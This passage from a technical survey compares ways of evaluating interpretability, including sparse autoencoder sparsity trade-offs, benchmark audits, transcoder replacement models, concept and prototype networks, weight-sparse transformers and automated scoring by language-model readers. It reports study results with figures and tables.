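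Mixing helps because a single direction can represent features that often occur together. Suppose feature B is present in 80% of the cases where feature A is, both have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one direction. If it represents A alone, it misses B in 80% of cases, for an average squared error of 0.8. If it uses A + 0.8B every time, the error is 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it is absent, which averages 0.16. The mixture has one fifth of the error, but a reader can no longer tell from it whether B is present.

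Features that rarely occur together also contaminate each other. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully fix the features, but starting with L0 too high and lowering it did.

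An L0 that is too high also causes mixing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs on a small artificial model that represented 22 concepts, usually with at most one or two present at a time.

| Active features allowed | Reconstruction error | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

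The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest concepts, where a concept counts as recovered if some feature points in nearly the same direction. Even in a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 features that matched a concept never became active when that concept was present.

Nobody knows the true L0 of real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for it indirectly in two small ones, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, by testing how well a few SAE features could identify known concepts in text. In most of these tests, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the models' true L0 is around 200, lowering an SAE's L0 below that gives the reader fewer features to look at but makes each one less trustworthy. An SAE with 200 active features per token may represent the model more accurately but still have too many features for a person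 to read.

They also propose a check that needs no labelled concepts. If features are mixtures, their directions overlap more, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest near the true L0. This held in the artificial data, but in Gemma the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0. The check is therefore better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the right one.

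A test based on word meanings also ranked SAEs differently from the curve. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" for the universe or for a gap between teeth. A good SAE should have the same strongest feature in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and different ones when the meaning differs. The older ReLU design did best, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, which researchers had developed to improve the curve. But Minegishi and colleagues allowed TopK at least 96 active features in a model whose activations are lists of only 768 numbers, so its poor result may not apply to sparser SAEs.

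### Testing what the features are good for

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They scored them on eight measures. One is loss recovered and another uses machine-written descriptions of the features. The other six test whether features match concepts and keep them apart:

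- *Sparse probing* finds the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative texts, and measures how accurately it classifies them by itself.
- *Absorption* measures how often a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role.
- *RAVEL* swaps feature strengths to change one fact without changing others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with French.
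- *Unlearning* suppresses features related to biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but little else.
- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, and tests whether deleting a few gender features corrects it.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the features for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

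A preference for low L0 can damage features directly, as absorption shows. On the token "pig", an SAE could activate one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal". It can lower L0 by including the mammal direction in the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but someone who uses the mammal feature to find text about mammals will miss text about pigs.

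On Gemma, the order of the designs on the curve often differed from their order on the other tests:

| Design | Loss recovered at a given L0 | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Worse than TopK | Best on five of the eight measures at the usual L0 |
| P-anneal | Worse than Gated | Better than Gated on absorption |
| ReLU | Worst | Best on sparse probing with one feature, if L0 is above 200 |

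Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups to learn general and specific concepts together, which probably protects the general ones from absorption. Adding features improved loss recovered for every design but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A larger SAE can therefore be higher on the curve even though its general features miss more of the examples they should detect.

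The tests also favour different values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, lower than the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for probing. Karvonen's team chose not to combine the measures into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary.

### An audit of the tests

The disagreement between the curve and the other tests counts against the curve only if those tests measure quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. (Chanin also helped to write the original benchmark.)

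To compare scores with a known answer, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Each test has a setting for how many SAE features it uses or deletes.

| Test | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
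| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Only sparse probing tracked the SAEs' true quality at every setting. Its row shows results for concepts that combine two or three of the features the SAEs were large enough to learn. Spurious correlation removal did reasonably well when it deleted ten features, but even then it scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500, better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation correlated more strongly with quality on features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than quality.

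Chanin ran two further checks on Gemma. In the first, which used SAEs saved at many points during training, scores on both of the weaker tests fell as training went on when 500 features were deleted. In the second, Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE. With 50 deletions, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them reliably. For the newer version of sparse probing with one feature, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

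Chanin recommends abandoning the two weaker tests, which removes part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. They still lead on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, but the audit did not cover absorption, and it could not check RAVEL against known features because the artificial data contain no facts about cities. We still have good reason to think that the curve misses something, but we are less certain how much.

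Small improvements are hard to detect even with the best test. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times, the highest-scoring SAE on several tests changed with each training run. Reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but an SAE with lower error can have worse features.

### Replacement models

An SAE describes the model's state at one layer but not how the model computes the next state. A *transcoder* also has sparse features, but it learns to predict the output of a model component from that component's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to replace all of a language model's multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. It kept the model's original attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from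 one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

The researchers call the result a replacement model and test how often its most likely next token matches the original's. For a small model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same token 50% of the time, with an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Matching the original is difficult partly because errors in one layer feed into the next. The test also left out the easiest tokens, using only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on its own task prompts, so agreement rates are comparable only when measured on the same text.

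To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back in and keep the attention pattern fixed. The output then matches the original exactly by construction, just as a post-hoc explanation has zero performance gap by construction. The useful measure is how much of the output comes from readable features and how much from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

A graph of the calculation has arrows running from the input tokens through the active features to the output. Two scores measure the graph's fidelity. *Completeness* is the share of the inputs to each node that come from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. *Replacement* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error. Replacement is stricter because errors accumulate along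 a path. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they explain 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step path.

The average number of steps from input to output also serves as a measure of simplicity, since a reader has fewer links to follow. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for two example prompts, one for fidelity and another for path length:

| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoder per layer |
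|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence. In one example, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered completeness to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. This is another trade-off between fidelity and size, but here the reader can choose the balance after training. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors recommend training transcoders with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, then removing nodes to make it sparse enough.

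The review also found that the fidelity scores can disagree. Training one transcoder further on the model's predictions reduced a standard measure of the difference between the replacement model's output and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a direct linear connection to each layer's transcoder lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that the SAE version with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than another version (0.167 compared with 0.162).

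A graph can score high on both and still leave out the interesting part of the calculation. When asked which of three dates marked the end of the Second World War, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option. That step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed.

Short paths can be misleading too. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a sequence in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is wrong. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful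 circuits* describes a small artificial model in which the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this kind of error, replacing multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations that gave the same answers.

Completeness and replacement scores cannot detect such errors, because they describe the graph and not the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the same internal values in the original model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A network trained to be sparse from the start avoids this problem, because people interpret the same network that makes the predictions.

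## Neural networks built to be interpretable

Developers can build a readable part into a neural network before they train it. In image recognition, this part is usually a layer of named concepts or of example patches. Evaluators then compare the network with one that lacks the readable part on the same task, just as they compare GAMs with boosted trees.

### Named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies an image in two steps. A network first scores the image on a list of concepts, such as "black wing". A linear model then predicts the class from those scores alone, so a reader can see which concepts counted for and against it. In the original design, people label the concepts in every training image, which is expensive, and a short list of concepts can make the model much less accurate. Newer versions use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns both images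 and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). A concept's score is the similarity between its vector and the image's, so a researcher can add thousands of concepts without labelling them in any image.

Adding concepts makes a model larger and tends to raise its accuracy, but part of the rise may have nothing to do with what the concepts mean. Suppose an image's vector e has 768 numbers, and V is the weight matrix of the best linear classifier on e. The concept scores are Ae, where each row of A is the vector for one phrase. If A has 768 independent rows, some weight matrix W satisfies WA = V, and with those weights the concept model makes exactly the same predictions as the classifier. This holds even if A contains random numbers, so a model with a thousand random directions labelled "black wing", "red bill" and so on would be just as accurate.

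This is a case of *information leakage*, where the scores carry information about the class that the concepts' names do not describe. Srivastava, Yan and Weng pointed out in *VLG-CBM* (2024) that models using random concepts can be about as accurate as leading concept models. They propose comparing models at the same small number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. With only five nonzero weights per class, the linear layer generally cannot rebuild V from random directions. A plot of accuracy against number of concepts is therefore more informative at small numbers than at large ones, and a second curve for random concepts would show the number at which named concepts stop being more accurate than random ones.

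Even a short list of concepts can be wrong for the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested this on photographs of 200 bird species in which people had marked 312 attributes. They measured precision, the share of concepts used for an image that were confirmed by its labels. The number of concepts below is calculated from their sparsity figures.

| Concept model | Accuracy | Concepts used per image | Precision |
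|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, trained on labels | 61.7% | 20 | 65% |
| Trained on labels, learned selection | 77.5% | 11 | 54% |
| CLIP scores, same selection method | 76.4% | 14 | 18% |
| CLIP scores, another selection method | 83.2% | 51 | 15% |

The two models in the middle are about equally accurate and similar in size, but the labels contradict about 11 of the 14 concepts that the CLIP version uses. The most accurate model has the lowest precision. CLIP's scores predicted whether a bird had a given attribute barely better than chance (AUROC 0.565), yet they supported 76% accuracy across 200 species. Information can also leak through the choice of concepts, which can encode the species because the selection step uses the image's full vector and learns only from the species labels.

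A common alternative to precision, the share of the 312 yes-or-no marks that are correct, hides the problem. The two middle models score 90% and 87% on this measure. As with accuracy for rare deteriorations, always answering "absent" would score about as well (roughly 90% on the paper's two example birds).

Panousis and Marcos combine accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of concepts not used) into a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The score is 0.72 for the version trained on labels and 0.38 for the CLIP version. However, precision doesn't measure omissions, so a model that named two of a bird's 30 attributes and nothing else would have perfect precision. The comparison also favours models trained on the same kind of labels that define precision.

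In one study, 50 people saw the concepts a model had used and judged whether its classification was right. Their average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with the combined score and 0.94 with precision alone. The published p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, too few to show that the combined score predicts trust better than precision alone. Trust in a model also doesn't show that people can tell when it is wrong.

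### Prototypes

Prototype networks for images store patches of training images instead of whole examples. One might classify a bird partly because its head looks like the head in a stored photograph. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, score such networks by multiplying accuracy by the average of three measures:

- *Sparsity* is higher when the network has fewer prototypes. For the simplest kind, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes, so one of their best models, with 253 prototypes for 200 species, scores 0.79.
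- *Consistency* measures how often a prototype responds to the same body part.
- *Stability* measures whether its response survives a little noise in the image.

They searched for good training settings twice, once for accuracy alone and once for the combined score. With ResNet-50, a standard network, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%, while the average of the three measures rose from 67.6 to 81.4. Across six such comparisons, that average rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points and accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points. As with Rashomon sets on tabular data, many models were almost equally accurate, and some of them scored much better on the proxy.

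The combined score for ResNet-50 rose from 0.584 to 0.702. With the better prototypes, it would have risen even if accuracy had fallen to 72%, so readers need to see accuracy and prototype quality separately. Willard and colleagues showed that prototypes can be improved with little loss of accuracy. Because they applied this search only to prototype networks, they didn't measure the accuracy gap between those networks and an ordinary network tuned with equal care.

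### Training with most weights at zero

In concept and prototype models, an ordinary network still computes the concept scores or prototype similarities. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead constrain every layer to have sparse weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this approach under interpretability by design, alongside training for sparse features and sparse attention.

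Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. The updates still covered every weight, so one set to zero could become nonzero again. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

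To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task on its own. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The search gives each node an on-off switch, and a node that is off is fixed at its average value on ordinary text. An algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise the task's loss plus a penalty for each node left on, then picks the circuit size that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The final score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks.

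One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

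At a similar loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Gao and colleagues also switched off only the circuit's nodes, which badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The trade-off depends on the size of the network. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, so the whole Pareto front moves. One reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also store information, and a wider network has more positions to choose from. Counting edges doesn't measure this information, just as L0 doesn't measure the total number of features in an SAE.

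Gao and colleagues also used another proxy for interpretability. They tested how well circuits work if each node can take only two values, which would make the node easier to describe. Allowing more nonzero weights generally improved results on this test but made circuits larger, and therefore worse by the circuit-size proxy. They acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy, and they also interpreted by hand three circuits chosen because they looked simple, spending about a day on each.

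The most convincing evidence that the researchers understood the model was that they could predict its mistakes. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

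The comparison at equal loss leaves out the computation needed to reach that loss. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, so given equal computation the dense model would predict better. Better software could reduce the difference but not remove it, because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

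One suggestion for interpreting existing dense models is to train a sparse model alongside each one, with layers that translate between the two networks' internal values. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

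### Explaining single weights

Finding small circuits for 20 chosen tasks does not show that the rest of the network is interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as near "shouted" and other verbs of speech.

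The test for a rule keeps the weight at zero except where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance this way, while restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule may cover at most half of the text, because a rule that always applied would pass the first check without explaining anything. The strictest version of the test requires the rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

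| Model | Weights explained, same text | Weights explained, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strict test, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, so the rules need testing on text the language model has not seen.

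Even in the best model, only 15% of the nonzero weights passed the strict test. Among weights with a large effect on predictions, roughly a quarter passed. Counting the zero weights as interpretable would make the result look much better. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have an explanation, then 99.15% of all weights are "interpretable", but nearly all of these do nothing. A rule also specifies only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

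### Guide Labs' language models

Guide Labs, which trains interpretable language models, says it has avoided a large loss of performance. Its models have a concept layer between the transformer and the final step that predicts tokens. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, three of its staff, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), described the layer's effect on performance as a "fixed tax". They trained two kinds of language model in three sizes, with and without the layer, on the same data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with the layer as without it, and the gap did not grow with size. The comparison is well matched, but it covers only performance.

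In June 2026 the company went further. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, interpretability improves as the models grow. The design in this report splits the transformer's final state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a sum of unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is the remainder. Each output score divides exactly into contributions from the three parts. But Guide Labs defines ε as h − k − u, so the parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. The exact division is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good, and the company uses four other measures:

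| Measure | What a good score shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | The model detects the concepts marked by the company's labelling software | Whether the labels are right |
| Independence loss | Named and unnamed parts have little linear relation | Whether they overlap in other ways |
| Concept contribution | Little of the output comes from ε | How much comes from *named* concepts |
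| Concept alignment | An AI judge finds that the words a concept promotes fit its name | Whether the model uses the concept as its name suggests |

All four measures improved with more computation. Training directly rewards the first three, and larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards. Ordinary models have no concept layer, so they cannot be scored on these measures. The trend shows that larger models of this design learn the layer better, but not that they are easier to understand than ordinary models. In the December comparison, which used a different measure, concept detection had stayed flat across model sizes.

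Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct, while more data improved the match between concepts and their names. Model size and data together explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for total computation alone.

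Steerling-8B, the company's eight-billion-parameter model, has a concept contribution of 0.876. The measure adds the absolute sizes of the contributions, so it can mislead when they cancel. If k adds 5 to an output score, u subtracts 5 and ε adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the net score comes entirely from ε.

The evidence for a fixed performance penalty is also weaker at this size. A fixed penalty would leave the rate of improvement unchanged, but the fitted exponents for loss are −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it for ordinary next-token models, and −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it for the other kind. Guide Labs suggests that the layer hurts the smallest models most, since it makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone and 4% in Steerling-8B. That is plausible, but it would make small models a poor guide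 to the penalty in large ones.

The company reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from it in their data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer.

Researchers at the company took a late checkpoint from the main training run and tested whether adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state would make it write about that concept. The concept appeared more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 2), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The company said this was because training had not included such changes, and added a training phase for them. Before that phase, good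 scores on the four measures did not guarantee that someone could use the concepts to control the model.

### Where the computation may have moved

*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduces SoLU, a method that changes how neurons respond so that strong activations survive and weak, spread-out ones shrink. With SoLU, more neurons each appeared to represent a single concept. Performance suffered at first, but an extra step that rescales the activations restored it. The paper raises an objection to its own method: if a readable network performs as well as an ordinary one, the part of the computation that is hard to read may have moved elsewhere.

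That rescaling step may also have restored the mixing. With four neurons, SoLU leaves the inputs (8, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 0, 1, 0) to about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). The rescaling then brings both patterns to the same overall size. Someone looking only at the activations before rescaling might dismiss the second pattern as noise, even though later layers receive it at full strength. The researchers warned that such features could be harder to find than in an ordinary model. Bağci and colleagues (2026) report separating mixed neurons at equal performance, which raises the same question of whether some mixing remains.

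In concept and prototype models, the network that produces the scores is an obvious place for computation that the interpretable part does not explain. In Steerling-8B, the whole transformer comes before the concept layer, so the layer can show which concepts the transformer computed but not how it computed them.

One way to test for hidden computation is to remove a component that could contain it and measure performance again. Guide Labs tried this with the remainder, ε, in a smaller model. Without ε, the concept contribution is 100% by construction, but the model lost so much capability that the company kept ε in its design. The predictions had evidently depended on something the concepts did not capture.

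Weight-sparse transformers leave less room for hidden computation because the constraint applies to every layer. The only large dense part is a table that adjusts the prediction based on the latest token, and its role is simple to describe. For the 20 tasks, Gao and colleagues could freeze everything outside the circuit and show that the model still performed the task. But on harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers also have no such test for the model's full behavior on ordinary code.

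## Language models as test readers

Another proxy for interpretability is how often a language model correctly predicts what a second model will do, given a description of that model or of one part of it. This test copies the simulation experiments with people but needs no human subjects, so it is still functionally-grounded evaluation. Researchers can also use it to compare a tree with a linear model, which they cannot do with counts of nodes and weights. But it only works as a proxy if the descriptions that are easy for the language model are also easy for people, and if the language model needs the description to predict correctly.

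### Matching images

The test reader with the best human evidence is for image networks, and it is an image-comparison model instead of a language model. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) builds on an existing experiment on single units, such as neurons. People see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The choice is easy if, for example, the unit responds to stripes.

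The Machine Interpretability Score replaces the person with a measure of image similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgments. For a new image q, let d(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The chance of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α(d(q₊) − d(q₋)))

Here q₊ is the new image that activates the unit more, q₋ is the other one, α is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images, and guessing gives 0.5.

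Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with earlier human results for 767 units from nine models. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limits any score's correlation to about 0.82. They also used the score to predict how people would do on untested units. In two networks, they picked the untested units with the highest and lowest scores and gave them to 236 new people, who found the high-scoring units much easier. The score's correlation with these new results was 0.85, and few other proxies have passed a test like this.

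They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54). In one network they followed through training, the score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass over the data, then fell as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, like colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

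This supports a trade-off but doesn't measure a performance gap, because nobody trained these models both with and without an interpretability method. The same line of research also casts doubt on sparsity as a proxy for the interpretability of single units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected the human data, found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how well people understood it. In an exploratory test, the machine score showed no systematic difference between a layer's original units and SAE features.

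### Predicting when a feature is active

For SAE features in language models, the usual procedure has two steps. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "names of Canadian cities". Another uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity in new texts. It can do so in three ways:

- In *simulation*, it predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activity.
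- In *detection*, it says whether a text activates the feature at all.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI later cut the cost about 150-fold by using detection and open models.

A low score may mean that the feature is unclear or only that the explanation is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore drop the explanation. Their reader sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature to a similar degree, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing is right 20% of the time. On 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, and the rank correlation between their accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85. The older scores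 agreed less well with the human results:

| Machine score | Correlation with people's accuracy at finding the odd text |
|---|---|
| Finding the odd text | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.48 |

The comparison favours the new task, because the human raters did only that task. The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 questions per feature. The choice of reader also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was right just 27% of the time.

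A feature can be easy to read without showing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from the random models scored about as well on fuzzing as features from the trained models. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

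The test items can also give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts that did not activate a feature and 1.9 in texts that did. For one feature, every non-activating text had two marks and every activating text had one, so counting marks gave the right answer on all 25 texts. Over about a thousand runs, a rule given the number of marks in the non-activating texts had an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

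This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, about chance, but the accuracy of a language model from the original runs changed by only 0.001. The study does show that 0.838 is hard to interpret without knowing what a reader could score while ignoring the explanation, but it doesn't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. Swapping in another feature's explanation is a useful check. On new texts without the position cues of the stored ones, one commercial model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

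### Whether the reader needs the explanation

The same problem arises when a language model reads explanations of a classifier's predictions. Researchers usually try to remove the reader's own knowledge by subtraction, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does:

simulatability = (accuracy with explanations) − (accuracy without them)

If the reader can predict 85% of a classifier's outputs without help and 87% with an explanation, the explanation's score is the difference, two percentage points. Better wording alone doesn't seem to add much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the most influential evidence as fluent text gave only very small gains.

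Small gains may also mean that the reader is not using the explanation. A language model predicting how a classifier will label a film review can judge the review itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. With only the task description and the class names, readers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation. Adding explanations changed few of their answers. The gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, where the readers' own judgment was less useful.

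Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops the reader from solving the task directly, but creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only gave the real class name behind each label. It beat every actual concept-based method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including it as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

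### Evolving models for a machine reader

Questions about an invented formula avoid this problem, because the reader can't know the answers beforehand. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to score tabular models, then has coding agents search for models that score well.

For each question, their program creates data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and trains a model on the data. The model's code then prints a text description. For a linear model, this might be

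y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o sees only the text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. The answer is 5.97, and the program accepts answers that are close enough. The score is the share of questions that GPT-4o gets right. There are 200 questions of six kinds:

| Kind | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 43 | What does the model predict for this input? |
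| Complex functions | 37 | What does it predict when the data contain thresholds or interactions? |
| Feature importance | 32 | Which feature matters most? |
| Sensitivity | 32 | How does the prediction change if x₀ rises by one? |
| Reverse questions | 28 | Which value of x₀ gives this prediction? |
| Structure | 28 | Can ten operations or fewer compute the prediction? |

A model's size and form still affect how well GPT-4o can answer questions about it. Across all the models it was tested on, GPT-4o answered a simple prediction question correctly 90% of the time, but only 24% of the time when twelve features all contributed. In one example, it failed a reverse question about a linear equation, although the equation contains everything needed to solve it.

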